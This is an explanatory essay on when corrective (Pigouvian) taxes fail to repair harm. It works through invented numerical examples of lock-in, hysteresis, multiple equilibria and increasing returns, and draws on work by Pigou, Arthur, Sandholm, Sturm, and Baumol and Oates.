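# When a corrective tax cannot repair the harm: irreversibility, lock-in and equilibrium selection

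## What a corrective tax does and what it assumes

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that the last unit does to other people. It is named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou (1877–1959). Taxes on petrol, alcohol and carbon emissions are similar, though legislators seldom set their rates by measuring harm. Because the harm, called an external cost, falls on others, the person choosing the activity has no reason to take it into account. The tax makes that person pay for the harm but still lets them decide whether to go ahead.

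A corrective tax slightly raises the price of each additional unit of a harmful activity, so people do a little less of it and the harm shrinks a little. Some harms do not respond to such small changes. A whole population may be stuck in a habit that no one gains by dropping alone. A lake may have passed a threshold beyond which cutting pollution back to its earlier level does not restore it. The thing harmed may be gone for good, or the person who ought to pay may be bankrupt or dead. To judge whether a tax can repair a given harm, we need to know how it works in an easy case and what makes that case easy.

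### A factory and its soot

In an invented example, a factory sells its goods at $300 each. The cost of making one more unit starts at $100 and rises by $2 with every unit, so the factory stops at 100 units a year, when the next would cost $300 to make. Every unit releases a ton of soot over the neighbouring town. Filters can catch the soot, at a cost of $1 for the first ton, $2 for the second and $50 for the fiftieth. The first ton to reach the town does $1 of damage, the second $2 and the hundredth $100.

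Without a tax, the factory captures none of its pollution. As Krugman, Wells and Graddy explain in their economics textbook, an extra ton of pollution costs the polluter nothing. They write that before the Clean Air Act of 1970, power plants in the American Midwest burned the cheapest coal, even though it was dirty, and did not scrub their emissions.

Now the government charges $40 for each ton that leaves the chimney. The factory filters the 40 tons that it can catch for less than $40 each. It also stops making the last 20 units, which earned less than $40 each, because every extra unit now adds a ton it must pay for. Output falls to 80 units, and 40 tons of soot still reach the town. The fortieth ton does $40 of harm, exactly the tax, so releasing either more or less soot would raise the combined cost of the harm, the filtering and the lost earnings.

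| Tax per ton | Units made | Tons caught | Tons released | Harm to the town | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $20 | 90 | 20 | 70 | $2,450 | $7,250 |
| $40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $60 | 70 | 60 | 10 | $50 | $7,250 |
| $100 | 67 | 67 | 0 | $0 | $6,667 |

The net gain is the value of sales, less the cost of production, filters and harm. The tax payment drops out, because the government gains what the factory loses. (The townspeople get cleaner air and no money.)

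The right rate is $40 even though the last ton of soot was doing $100 of harm when the tax came in. A $100 tax would stop the soot altogether, but the factory would then spend $67 to catch a last ton that would have done almost no harm. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) makes the same point with a factory whose smoke does 50 cents of damage per unit of output now but would do 20 cents after the best adjustments, so the correct tax is 20 cents.

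The effect of a corrective tax also depends on what the government taxes. CORE Econ's online textbook unit *Market successes and failures* describes banana plantations whose pesticide harms a fishery. Bananas sell at $400 a ton, and a tax of $105 a ton cuts the harvest from 80,000 tons to 38,000. The tax falls on the bananas because the model allows no other way to grow them. Where another way exists, CORE Econ recommends taxing the pesticide. Likewise, a tax on the soot factory's goods would give it no reason to install filters, and even the best such tax would bring the net gain only to $6,667.

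The rate can also vary with quantity. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell object to comparing regulation with a tax fixed at one rate when harm is not proportional to quantity. The state could instead charge for each ton according to the harm it adds, so the factory would pay $1 for the first ton, $2 for the second and so on. The factory would then choose 40 tons by itself, and the government would not need to know what filters cost.

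### Pigou's argument

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou observed that people invest where their own return is highest and ignore the social return, which also counts gains and losses to everyone else. When the two returns differ, self-interest no longer makes national income as large as it could be. This can happen when A, while serving B for payment, incidentally injures other people who cannot enforce compensation. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople spend more on laundry, cleaning and lighting. A and B cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the injured people are not parties to it. The state can intervene, and Pigou thought "bounties and taxes" were its most obvious instruments. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol in nearly all countries and to the British petrol duty, which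 paid for roads.

Pigou also attached conditions to intervention. He wrote that a gap between private and social returns makes only a prima facie case for it, because public authorities are themselves liable to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He also saw problems that a bounty alone would not solve. Builders acting independently would never produce a well-planned town, whatever each of them built, so some authority had to plan the whole. In *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, the historians Aslanbeigui and Oakes call it a mistake to suppose that he advocated taxes on external costs. On their reading, he analysed the conditions under which particular policies would work. That claim may go a little far, since his remarks on drink and petrol do sound like approval, but he was much more cautious than the term "Pigouvian tax" suggests.

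### What the tax takes for granted

In the soot example, the net gain peaks at $8,000 and falls on either side. An official who knew only which direction raised the net gain would still reach the peak, provided there is only one. Pigou's proof openly assumes that only one arrangement of resources equalises social returns everywhere. This is true if each further unit of resources put into an industry yields less than the one before. It may not be true if a larger industry can organise itself better, or if people acquire a taste by indulging it, as he thought they did with music and tobacco. Welfare may then have several peaks of different heights, and small steps lead to the nearest one, which may not be the highest. For such cases he proposed a temporary bounty, large enough to "jerk the industrial system" off the lower peak and let it settle on the highest.

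Sandholm's *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005) gives a condition under which charges equal to external costs lead a large group of people to one efficient outcome from any starting point. The condition is that the total of what people gain or lose through each other's choices is a concave function of what the group does (its graph bends downward throughout, so it cannot have two separate peaks). Traffic congestion can meet this condition, but the choice of a shared technical standard, where each user gains from the others, generally does not. The charges then typically leave several outcomes where the group could settle, and if people always switch to whatever makes them better off, the one they reach depends on where they began.

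The example also assumes that damage changes smoothly. Each ton of soot does slightly more harm than the last, so the harm from one ton is a reasonable estimate of the harm from the next. If the sixtieth ton instead poisoned the town's reservoir, at a cost of $10,000, an inspector who measured the damage from the fifty-ninth would find only $59 of harm and no sign of the jump. The kind of schedule Kaplow and Shavell have in mind could include the jump, but only if somebody knew which ton would cause it.

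A corrective tax also assumes that regulators can measure the harm and collect the charge. Baumol and Oates considered measurement the main difficulty. Pollution affects so many people, and so much of the damage is to health or to the look of a place, that they saw little hope of reliable figures for the current harm, let alone for the harm at an optimum nobody has observed. They proposed instead choosing an acceptable level of pollution, somewhat arbitrarily, and raising the charge until emissions fall to it. This method does not identify the best level, but it reaches the chosen one at the lowest total cost. Under either approach, the polluter must be identifiable and able to pay when the charge is due.

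Finally, a government that sets the wrong rate must be able to correct it by adjusting it. Baumol and Oates warn that repeated adjustment may not reach the best rate, even in theory, as in the soot factory example. Suppose the government sets the tax each year equal to the harm of the last ton released. It begins at $100, and the soot stops. The marginal harm is now zero, so the tax falls to zero, all 100 tons come back, and the cycle repeats forever. A government that started with no tax and moved a third of the way towards the measured harm each year would charge $33, then $39, then $40. Gradual adjustment works here because a mistake causes only a year of soot or needless filtering and doesn't stop the next year's rate from working.

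### An island with two sides of the road

The factory decides alone, and any change in the tax changes what it does. Each extra dollar of tax prevents another ton and a half of soot. In other cases, each person's best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) describes an island where cars arrive at about the same time and the drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first some keep left and some keep right. Once one side happens to have enough more drivers than the other, the rest choose it too.

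Suppose driving on one side of the road is worth $100 a day to a driver if everyone else drives on that side too, and proportionately less if fewer do. When 60 per cent keep left, a driver gets $60 on the left and $40 on the right. Drivers on the right switch, which makes the left more attractive still, and soon everybody drives on the left. If only 40 per cent keep left at the start, everybody ends up on the right.

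An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The island has three: everyone drives on the left, everyone drives on the right, or drivers split evenly. The first two are stable, because a few confused drivers soon correct themselves. The even split is an equilibrium because driving on either side then costs $50, but it is unstable, since one extra car on either side upsets it. Arthur compares such a situation to a pencil balanced on its point. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process leads to it. The basin of "everyone left" is every split with more than half the drivers on the left, and the even split marks its edge.

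Suppose everyone drives on the right, but the left would be better for the island, perhaps because of how its junctions are built. The government charges $30 a day for driving on the right. A driver who stays now gets $70, while one who moves to the left alone gets nothing and risks a collision, so nobody moves. The charge has shifted the edge of the basin from 50 per cent of drivers on the left to 35, but this has no effect when no one is on the left. A charge above $100 would move even the first driver, and the government could abolish it once everyone had followed. Arthur calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the options' payoffs can alter later choices. The soot was flexible in this sense, but the side of the road is not. Arthur concludes that marginal inducements to individual drivers would probably fail and that the government would have to use other means.

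### Four meanings of "irreversible"

The island's driving habit is irreversible in the sense that no driver has a reason to switch sides first. But nothing physical holds it in place. The whole population could switch on an announced night and would have no reason to switch back. Economists call such a state lock-in when earlier choices have produced it. Lock-in violates the assumption of a single peak, and the remedy has to move many people at once.

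Harm can also be hard to reverse for physical reasons. A lake may turn murky when fertiliser runoff from fields reaches a certain level, and clear again only when the runoff falls far below that level. This is called hysteresis. Even if the farmers all agreed to return to last year's runoff, the water would stay murky because the lake itself has changed. Hysteresis violates the assumption that damage changes smoothly with runoff, and a tax that would have protected the lake beforehand may be much too low to restore it.

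Other losses cannot be reversed, or not within any useful time. Banana growers on Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone, first listed as carcinogenic in 1979, until it was banned in 1993. CORE Econ reports that chlordecone is likely to remain in the soil for 700 years. A high enough charge in the 1970s could have led growers to switch to an alternative. A charge today could fund compensation but would not clean the soil. In 2013 fishermen in Martinique blockaded a port until the French government promised $2.6 million in aid, which helped them but did not restore the fishery. A corrective tax can still deal with harm of this kind if the government gets the rate right in advance, but the government can no longer learn the right rate from experience.

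A corrective tax also assumes that the harm can be charged to whoever chose to risk it. This assumption fails when the damage is more than the responsible party can pay for. A firm worth $10 million whose accident does $1 billion of damage can pay for only one per cent of it, so the threat of the full bill deters it no more than a bill for $10 million would. Lawyers call such a firm judgement-proof. In an extreme case, the disaster also destroys the courts and the treasury that would have collected the money. The assumption can fail even if someone else has the means to repair the damage.

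A harm can be irreversible in more than one of these senses, so the answer in one row of the table does not determine the answers in the other rows.

| What is irreversible | Assumption that fails | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A self-sustaining pattern of choices | Welfare has one peak | Under the tax, would anyone gain by changing while everyone else stayed put? |
| A physical system with hysteresis | Damage changes smoothly | If the pressure went back to its old level, would the system go back too? |
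| A loss that nothing restores | Adjusting the rate corrects a mistake | Could any later payment or change of behaviour bring back what is lost? |
| An event after which nobody can be charged | Someone can measure the harm and collect the charge | After the event, who could still pay, and who could make them? |

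## Checking whether a bad outcome can persist under the tax

The island's drivers stayed on the worse side of the road because anyone who switched alone would have lost by it. A corrective tax changes what a person gains or loses by switching alone, which may or may not be enough to end a bad outcome. The test is to set the tax equal to the harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity at the bad outcome, then check whether anyone would gain by changing while everyone else stayed put. If so, the outcome starts to break down; otherwise it can last indefinitely under the tax, even when everyone would be better off at a different outcome.

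When people pay for all the harm they do to others and are paid for all the good, they gain from a change exactly when it raises total welfare. A bad outcome can therefore persist under the tax if no one person could raise total welfare by changing alone.

### Large cars and the side of the road

In an invented town, everyone drives either a small car or a large one. A large car protects its driver but endangers everybody else, especially people in small cars. The table shows each car's weekly value to its driver and the total harm that one more large car does to the other drivers, which sets the tax.

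| Share of large cars | Small car | Large car | Tax on a large car | Large car after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $90 | $50 | $40 |
| Half | $75 | $75 | $40 | $35 |
| All | $50 | $60 | $30 | $30 |

Without the tax, the town could stay stuck with large cars for decades, even though everyone would be better off with small ones. When everyone has a large car, each driver gets $60, and one who switched to a small car alone would get $50. When everyone has a small car, each gets $100 and nobody wants a large one, so that outcome lasts too.

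With the tax, a driver in a town full of large cars is left with $30 but would have $50 after switching to a small one. Because a small car leaves its driver better off at every mix of cars, drivers keep switching until no large cars remain. The switch passes the test because the first driver to make it loses $10 of safety and spares the others $30 of danger. So finding several equilibria without a tax does not prove that several will remain with it.

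The bad outcome can also persist on the island. Suppose driving on the left is worth $120 a day if everyone does it, driving on the right is worth $100 if everyone does it, and everyone currently drives on the right. One more driver on the right benefits the others by $100 in all, because they want others to drive on the same side, while one more driver on the left benefits nobody, because no one else is there. The correct price is therefore a $100 subsidy for driving on the right, the worse side. A driver who switched to the left alone would lose both $100 of convenience and the subsidy.

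The subsidies change as drivers move, but they never help the island across. At any split, a driver's benefit to the others on one side equals the driver's own benefit from being there, so correct prices double the value of both sides. The edge of the basin stays where it was, at about 45 per cent of drivers on the left. (The $30 charge in the earlier example did shift the edge, but nobody had set it by measuring harm.)

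Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proves the general result for large groups. If each choice carries a price equal to its current effect on others, a person's payoff from a choice equals the rate at which total welfare changes as more people make that choice. People who keep switching to choices with higher payoffs therefore raise total welfare until it reaches a local maximum, and which one they reach depends on where they started. The concavity condition described earlier leaves only one maximum, so the tax can guarantee the best outcome even where it was not guaranteed before. Sandholm shows that models of traffic, computer networks and pollution can meet this condition.

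Concavity is sufficient for a single peak, but not necessary. If x is the share of large cars, total welfare per driver in the town is 100 − 60x + 20x². This curve bends upward, but it falls from x = 0 to x = 1, so its only peak is at x = 0, where there are no large cars. On the island, where x is the share on the left, the total is 120x² + 100(1 − x)². It has peaks of $120 at x = 1 and $100 at x = 0, with a trough of about $55 between them.

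The analysis so far assumes a tax that changes with the harm. A government could instead start with the textbook rate, which equals the harm at the best outcome. On the island, this would be a $120 subsidy for driving on the left, enough to move even the first driver. But the government would need to know already that everyone driving on the left was the best outcome. The method also fails if the benefits of joining others level off once most people have joined. The last person to join then adds very little, and a subsidy equal to that small benefit will not move the first person.

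### The laundry that closed

Harm can create several peaks even when nobody wants to copy their neighbours. Economists study this as non-convexity. A set of possible production plans is convex if any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Baumol and Bradford showed in 1972 that a strong enough harm from one producer to another can make the set non-convex. David Starrett gave a reason in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, published the same year. A firm that suffers from pollution can shut down, after which more pollution does it no further harm.

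Suppose a laundry earns $1,000 a week in clean air, loses $20 for each ton of soot from the factory next door, and closes when the soot reaches 50 tons. The factory earns $8 for each ton it releases, up to 100 tons. Together they earn $1,000 with no soot, $400 at 50 tons and $800 at 100 tons.

If an inspector arrives when the factory is releasing 100 tons, the last ton harms nobody, so a tax equal to the harm from that ton would be zero. The same would be true at 99 tons or at 60. The factory would keep operating, and the pair would earn $200 a week less than under the best arrangement. A tax of $20 a ton would stop the soot and let a laundry operate again, but that may not be an improvement. If the laundry could earn only $600 in clean air, the factory alone would be the better arrangement, and the $20 tax would cost the pair $200 a week. In both cases, the inspector would measure $20 of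 harm from the first ton and none from the hundredth.

Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter from the second edition of *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1988), explain that taxes cannot remove the difficulty because they influence what producers choose within the set of possibilities, while the shape of the set depends on technology. Baumol and Oates warn that prices may even lead producers away from the best outcome. They also show that even a minor harm can create the dent when returns are constant throughout, as they are for this factory and laundry until one of them stops.

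Economists still disagree about what causes the problem. Starrett assumed a market in permissions to pollute, where a closed laundry would sell any number of them at any price above zero, so no price could balance the market. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, reply that the failure comes from the kind of market Starrett assumed, not from external harm itself, and propose a model that treats property rights explicitly. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* goes further, denying that harmful external effects have any special connection with non-convexity. Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles the two models by separating harmful things that producers make, such as pollution, from those that nobody produces, and finds the non-convexity only with the former. The dispute matters more for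 designing a market in pollution rights than for the tax, because a tax inspector will find no harm at 100 tons whichever side is right.

### Two households and an industry

External benefits can produce the same trap. *How to Fix a Coordination Failure* (Sturm, 2023) describes an economy of two households, each working in either a traditional sector or an industrial one. Traditional work yields a fixed amount, say 1.5 units per household. Industrial work yields more per household when more households do it. In the simplest version, a household produces 1 unit if it is the only one in the industrial sector, and each produces 2 if both work there.

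Two households produce 3 in total if both are traditional and 4 if both are industrial, so both should industrialise. But if only one moves, it produces 1 instead of 1.5, and the total falls to 2.5. A corrective subsidy pays industrial workers for making each other more productive, so a lone mover receives no subsidy. (In Sturm's version the mover is offered even less than 1, because employers pay the going wage, which is zero in an empty industry.) If both households already work in industry, the subsidy raises each one's wage to 4 and neither leaves. Both the good and the bad outcome can therefore persist under the corrective policy.

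Sturm quotes Pigou's description of such outcomes as "the tops of hills higher than the surrounding country", only one of which is the highest. The two households are at an outcome with a height of 3 and know of another with a height of 4, but if one household switches alone, the height falls to 2.5, so neither will switch first.

### History, expectations and risk

When two outcomes can each persist under the tax, something else must determine which one occurs. On the island, it was history, specifically the early drivers' choices. Expectations can also determine the outcome. A household might accept a low industrial wage this year if it expected other households to move into industry too and wages to rise as a result. If enough households believed this and acted on it, wages would rise as they expected.

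Paul Krugman's *History versus expectations* (1991) describes when expectations can determine the outcome. Workers move between two industries, one of which pays more as it grows, and moving costs more when many do it at once. If workers care little about the future, move slowly or gain little extra pay as the industry grows, their initial division between the industries determines the outcome. Otherwise, there is a middle range of initial divisions from which the economy could go either way, depending on what people expect. In Krugman's simplest version, this range exists when r² is less than 4βγ, where r is the interest rate, β is how strongly pay rises with the industry's size and γ is the speed at which workers move.

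Kiminori Matsuyama reached a similar conclusion the same year with a model in which each person chooses farming or manufacturing once, for life. An economy of farmers can industrialise only as new generations replace the old, so the young have to guess what people not yet born will choose. Within the range where expectations determine the outcome, a government might achieve more with a believable announcement than with a marginal subsidy, but outside that range nobody has reason to believe the announcement.

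David Frankel and Ady Pauzner (2000) described a case in which beliefs have less room to determine the outcome. In their model, the advantage of one sector over the other wanders randomly, and people can switch sectors only occasionally. Sometimes the advantage becomes so large that one choice is best whatever others do. People who know this can reason backwards from those extreme cases to less extreme ones, and only one equilibrium survives. Sturm points out that several equilibria can return if the advantage keeps reverting to its average, because the extreme cases then have less influence.

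Another thing that can decide is how risky each choice is when others are unpredictable. In a two-choice game with equal payoffs for all, a choice is risk-dominant if it pays more when others are equally likely to do either. Change the traditional yield from 1.5 to 1.6. A household that thinks the other is as likely to go one way as the other expects 1.5 from industry, halfway between 1 and 2. Traditional work is therefore risk-dominant, although both households would get 2 if they industrialised together. (At 1.5 the choices tie.)

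Corrective prices can reverse this. A household that joins the other in industry produces 2 and raises the other's output by 1, so it receives 3 under prices based on each household's actual effect. A lone industrial household still receives 1. If the other household is equally likely to choose industry or not, industry is now worth 2 on average, compared with 1.6 for the alternative. The bad outcome remains an equilibrium because a household that moves to industry alone still loses.

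### Waiting for enough mistakes

Sandholm's *Pigouvian Pricing* paper uses this effect to address the local-peak problem, without requiring total payoffs to be concave. People in his model reconsider their choices one at a time. They usually choose the option with the highest payoff but occasionally choose another, and a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses them. Prices follow the external effects that people currently cause, so the group tends to move toward a local peak in total welfare. Mistakes move it away from that peak and occasionally far enough to reach a different one. The highest peak is the hardest to leave by accident. Sandholm proves that, when mistakes are rare enough, the group spends nearly all its time in the long run at the outcome with the greatest total welfare, wherever it began.

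The proof uses a formula for the share of time the group spends in each state. If each person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η measures how erratic people are, then under these prices that share is proportional to exp(total welfare/η). For the two households, with a traditional yield of 1.5 and η at 0.25, both work in industry 98 per cent of the time. Without the prices, both work in industry 44 per cent of the time and both do traditional work another 44 per cent. If both start in traditional work, they take about 18 turns on average to reach industry together with the prices in place.

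The switch is quick when one mistake is enough to cause it, but in a large group many people must make the same mistake at about the same time. Suppose each driver on the island strays onto the left one day in ten, independently of the others, and every morning all drivers choose the side that would have been better in yesterday's traffic. The island switches to the left only if at least 46 per cent of them stray on the same day. The average wait for that is less than two years with ten drivers, about 380 years with twenty, and about 1.7 million years with forty.

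Sandholm raises this objection himself, noting that the expected wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population. He hopes the theorem will be more useful where people deal mainly with their neighbours. A few neighbours could then switch by accident, find the new choice worthwhile among themselves and spread it to others nearby, without many people across the country having to switch by accident at once. The underlying result about the highest hill does hold when people interact locally, but Sandholm left it to future research to show that his prices work there. Until somebody shows that the relevant group is small or local enough, the theorem gives a government little assurance of a result within a useful time.

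### Paying people for whom they bring along

A corrective subsidy pays a person for the direct effect of a choice, holding everyone else's choices fixed, so it pays nothing to someone who switches alone. Sturm proposes also paying for the choice's effect on later people's choices, and calls this "super-Pigouvian" policy.

Suppose one of the two households chooses first and the other sees its choice before deciding. The government starts with the second household and sets its pay so that the gap between sectors equals the difference in total output. If the first household stayed in traditional work, the second gets 1.5 for doing the same and 1 for moving into industry. If the first industrialised, the second gets 1.5 in traditional work and 3 in industry, a difference of 1.5, because its choice determines whether total output is 2.5 or 4. The second household will therefore copy the first.

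The government can now set the earlier household's pay for each choice, taking that response into account. Total output is 3 if the earlier household stays traditional and 4 if it goes into industry. It gets 1.5 for staying traditional and 2.5 for industrial work, so it goes into industry and the later household follows. Their wages add up to 5.5 while output is 4, and the government recovers the difference through a lump-sum tax, which is the same whatever a household chooses. The promise to the later household is essential, because if the government assumed that household would stay traditional regardless, it would offer the earlier one 1 for industrial work, and nothing would change.

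Sturm proves that every equilibrium under such prices is efficient, both in this example and in a general model where people act one at a time. The result depends partly on this timing, which lets each person see what earlier people did, so nobody has to guess what others are doing at that moment. Sturm argues that the timing assumption matters little when each person is too small to affect anyone else's best choice, as with workers deciding where to live, but accepts that it may matter for large firms.

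In an efficient equilibrium, the new prices give the same incentives as ordinary corrective prices. At the bad outcomes, unlike ordinary ones, they give at least one person an incentive to act differently.

Each approach asks the government and the public to know different things.

| Approach | What the government must know | What people must know | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corrective prices | External effects of choices at the present outcome | Prices along the path they expect | An outcome that no small change improves |
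| Sandholm's prices, with random choices | How many people make each choice now, and how each choice affects others at any mix | What each choice pays now | The best outcome most of the time, after a wait |
| Sturm's prices | What people would pay for each other's choices, including the later reactions | Prices that would follow any choice, even one they expect nobody to make | An efficient outcome throughout |
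| Direct orders | The best outcome itself | Nothing | The best outcome, if people obey |

Neither Sandholm's government nor Sturm's needs to know which outcome is best. Sandholm's also doesn't need to know people's private tastes, such as whether a particular driver prefers to drive on the left. Sturm's has the harder task because it must find out how one person's move would change what others do. He suggests that social scientists could estimate those reactions, much as climate scientists estimate the damage from a ton of carbon before anyone puts a price on it. That may be optimistic, because people stuck in a bad outcome have, by definition, seldom been observed leaving it, so there may be little data to estimate from.

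### South Korea in the 1970s

To see how much such a scheme might be worth, Sturm fitted a model to South Korea's 1973–1979 drive to build up its heavy and chemical industries. The government subsidised loans to makers of steel, machinery, chemicals and similar goods, and exempted them from some tariffs and trade restrictions. In the model, each firm can pay a higher fixed cost for a more productive technology. Firms buy each other's products, so one firm's investment can make another's more worthwhile.

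Under corrective subsidies, whether investments reinforce each other depends on three numbers: how readily workers enter the industry when wages rise (an elasticity of 1.23), labour's share of costs (0.32) and how easily buyers can replace one firm's product with another's (an elasticity of 5). Investments reinforce each other if 1 + 1.23 is greater than 0.32 × (5 − 1). The left side is 2.23 and the right side is 1.28, so they do.

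With ordinary corrective subsidies, the model has more than one equilibrium. In the most pessimistic, firms that start with the old technology keep it because each expects the others to do the same. In the most optimistic, every firm invests at its first opportunity. If at least about 12 per cent of firms start with the new technology, even the pessimistic equilibrium usually leads to industrialisation. The optimistic equilibrium is the efficient one here, so super-Pigouvian policy would secure it.

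The gain over the pessimistic equilibrium is equivalent to a permanent rise of about 2 per cent in value added in these industries. It is modest because the new technology costs almost as much as it adds to production. An economy can therefore be stuck at a lower local optimum that no corrective subsidy will move it from, and still have little to gain by leaving, so the difference between the two optima needs to be estimated separately.

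The 2 per cent is also not evidence that South Korea was trapped, because Sturm chose the size of the random shocks and the speed at which productivity returns to normal to illustrate how several equilibria can arise. He used the real programme to estimate other parts of the model, but did not judge whether the programme's subsidies resembled either scheme.

The subsidies Sturm calculates are almost identical to ordinary corrective ones except in a narrow band around the 12 per cent threshold. There they reach about five times a firm's fixed costs, because a firm that pushes the economy past the threshold does so much good. The government would not have to pay that much, since covering the extra fixed cost of the new technology would be enough to persuade a firm to invest. But firms would have to believe that the payment would come, and officials would have to know roughly where the threshold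 was. Officials who were unsure could spread the subsidy over a wider band, but this would encourage some investments that were not worth making.

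## Checking whether increasing returns have locked a choice in

In Sturm's model of South Korea, firms might never adopt the new technology under corrective subsidies if too few had it at the start. Similar thresholds arise when buyers choose in turn between two products with increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each product improves as more people buy it. Increasing returns can lock a whole market into one product permanently, and a corrective subsidy may then have no effect or even support the worse product.

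The standard model comes from the 1983 working paper in which Arthur described the island of drivers. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change a choice once the economy has locked it in.

### Two lamps

In an invented port, everyone owns an old lantern that will eventually break. When it does, the owner must immediately buy lamp A or lamp B and keep it. Householders value A $2 more than B because it is brighter, while sailors value B $2 more than A because it stays lit in the wind. The next buyer is equally likely to be a householder or a sailor. The makers learn from every sale, so each lamp sold makes the next one of the same type worth 10 cents more to its buyer.

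This is Arthur's model with numbers added. It keeps his assumptions that nobody can wait for the lamps to improve, that a lamp does not change after it is bought, and that no company controls either design or its price.

At first householders buy A and sailors buy B, so each sale raises or lowers A's lead over B by one at random (a random walk). If the lead reaches 20, A's extra experience is worth 20 × $0.10 = $2, which cancels a sailor's preference for B. Assuming that buyers who find the lamps equally good take the leading one, sailors then buy A too, every sale lengthens the lead, and B never sells again. If B gets 20 ahead, the same happens to A. These two points are called absorbing barriers because the walk never returns from them. From a level start, it takes 400 sales on average to reach one.

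An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, models the contest as a gambler who plays until he is ruined or rich. When both types of buyer are equally common, a lamp's chance of winning is its distance from the barrier at which it loses, divided by the distance between the two barriers. (The appendix prints this formula with A and B swapped.) From a level start, each lamp has a chance of 20/40, or one half. If sailors preferred B by $6 instead of $2, A would need a lead of 60 to win them over, and its chance would fall to 20/80, or one quarter.

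Luck matters much less when one type of buyer is more common. If 55 per cent of buyers were householders, A would win 98 per cent of the time from a level start, and 63 per cent of the time even from 15 behind. The market would still lock in, but anyone who knew the mix of buyers could usually predict which lamp would win.

### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Suppose instead that each sale of A made the next A worth 10 cents less, perhaps because its makers were running short of good brass. Once A was more than 20 ahead, householders would switch to B and the lead would shrink. The barriers would then reflect the walk back towards the middle instead of absorbing it. Arthur's example of such diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes costlier as builders use up the best dam sites. With constant returns, past sales make no difference, so householders always buy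 A, sailors always buy B, and there are no barriers.

Arthur compares the three cases on four properties. An outcome is efficient if buyers never pass over options that would have given higher payoffs than the ones they chose. It is flexible if, as with the soot, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can still alter later choices. It is predictable if someone who knows everything except the order in which buyers choose can forecast market shares more and more accurately as sales accumulate. It is ergodic if different orders of buyers almost always lead to the same shares. A "no" in the table means the model does not guarantee the property.

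| Returns to adoption | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

A small subsidy can fail even when nothing has locked in, so its failure is weak evidence of lock-in. With constant returns, a 10-cent subsidy for B changes nobody's choice, because everybody prefers A by $2. A large temporary subsidy is a better test. If the port paid $3 to every buyer of B for a year, householders would buy B that year under constant returns and go back to A when the payments stopped. Under increasing returns, they might keep buying B.

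A subsidy may have little effect even when the outcome is flexible. With diminishing returns, a 10-cent subsidy on B makes householders switch to B when A's lead reaches 19 instead of 20. A loses an occasional sale, but in the long run each lamp still gets half the market.

A market can also lock in without being inefficient. Lamps A and B improve at the same rate, so the port as a whole does equally well with either. The loss comes when the option buyers didn't choose would have improved faster. In a town where all buyers are alike, suppose lamp A is worth $10 at first and gains 10 cents with each sale, while lamp B is worth $8 at first and gains 30 cents. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. The first 100 buyers get lamps worth $1,495 in total. If they had all bought B, their lamps would have been worth $2,285. The next buyer still takes A, because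 A is now worth $20 and B is worth $8.

A corrective subsidy would favour the worse product, as it did on the island. If another 1,000 people will buy lamps and all will choose A, one more sale of A now is worth 10 cents to each of them, so the subsidy is $100 for buying A and zero for buying B.

### A subsidy before and after lock-in

In the port example, suppose A leads by 15 when the government decides it wants B to win, perhaps because A causes fires. A is 35 sales from losing and the barriers are 40 apart, so without intervention A has a 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, chance of winning.

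Now the government pays $1 to every buyer of B. A needs a lead of 30 to win over the sailors, while B needs a lead of 10 to win over the householders. The barriers are still 40 apart, but A now loses if its lead falls by 25 sales, so its chance of winning drops to 62.5 per cent. (If buyers who found the lamps equally good stuck to their own favourite, A's chance would be 85.7 per cent without the subsidy and 61.9 per cent with it.) Each 10 cents of subsidy lowers A's chance by 2.5 percentage points. The government could also guarantee that B wins by paying more than $3.50, which would outweigh both A's $1.50 advantage from extra experience and a householder's $2 preference.

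If it waits until A leads by 140, A's extra experience is worth $14. Sailors would lose $12 by buying B, and householders would lose $16. A subsidy of $11 changes no one's choice. With a subsidy just above $12, sailors buy B, and with one just above $16, everybody does. At $14, sailors buy B and householders buy A, so the lead begins to wander again. It is equally likely to fall to 120, where householders also buy B, or to rise to 160, where sailors go back to A.

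The smallest subsidy that changes anyone's choice is the lead in sales times the gain per sale, minus the strongest preference for the trailing product. Here that is 140 × $0.10 − $2 = $12. An official who suspects lock-in therefore needs to estimate all three numbers.

The subsidy must also last long enough. Suppose the government pays $17, so that every buyer takes B and A's lead falls by one with each sale.

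| Subsidised sales of B | A's lead | B's chance of winning if the subsidy stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0% |
| 120 | 20 | 0% |
| 130 | 10 | 25% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | −10 | 75% |
| 160 | −20 | 100% |

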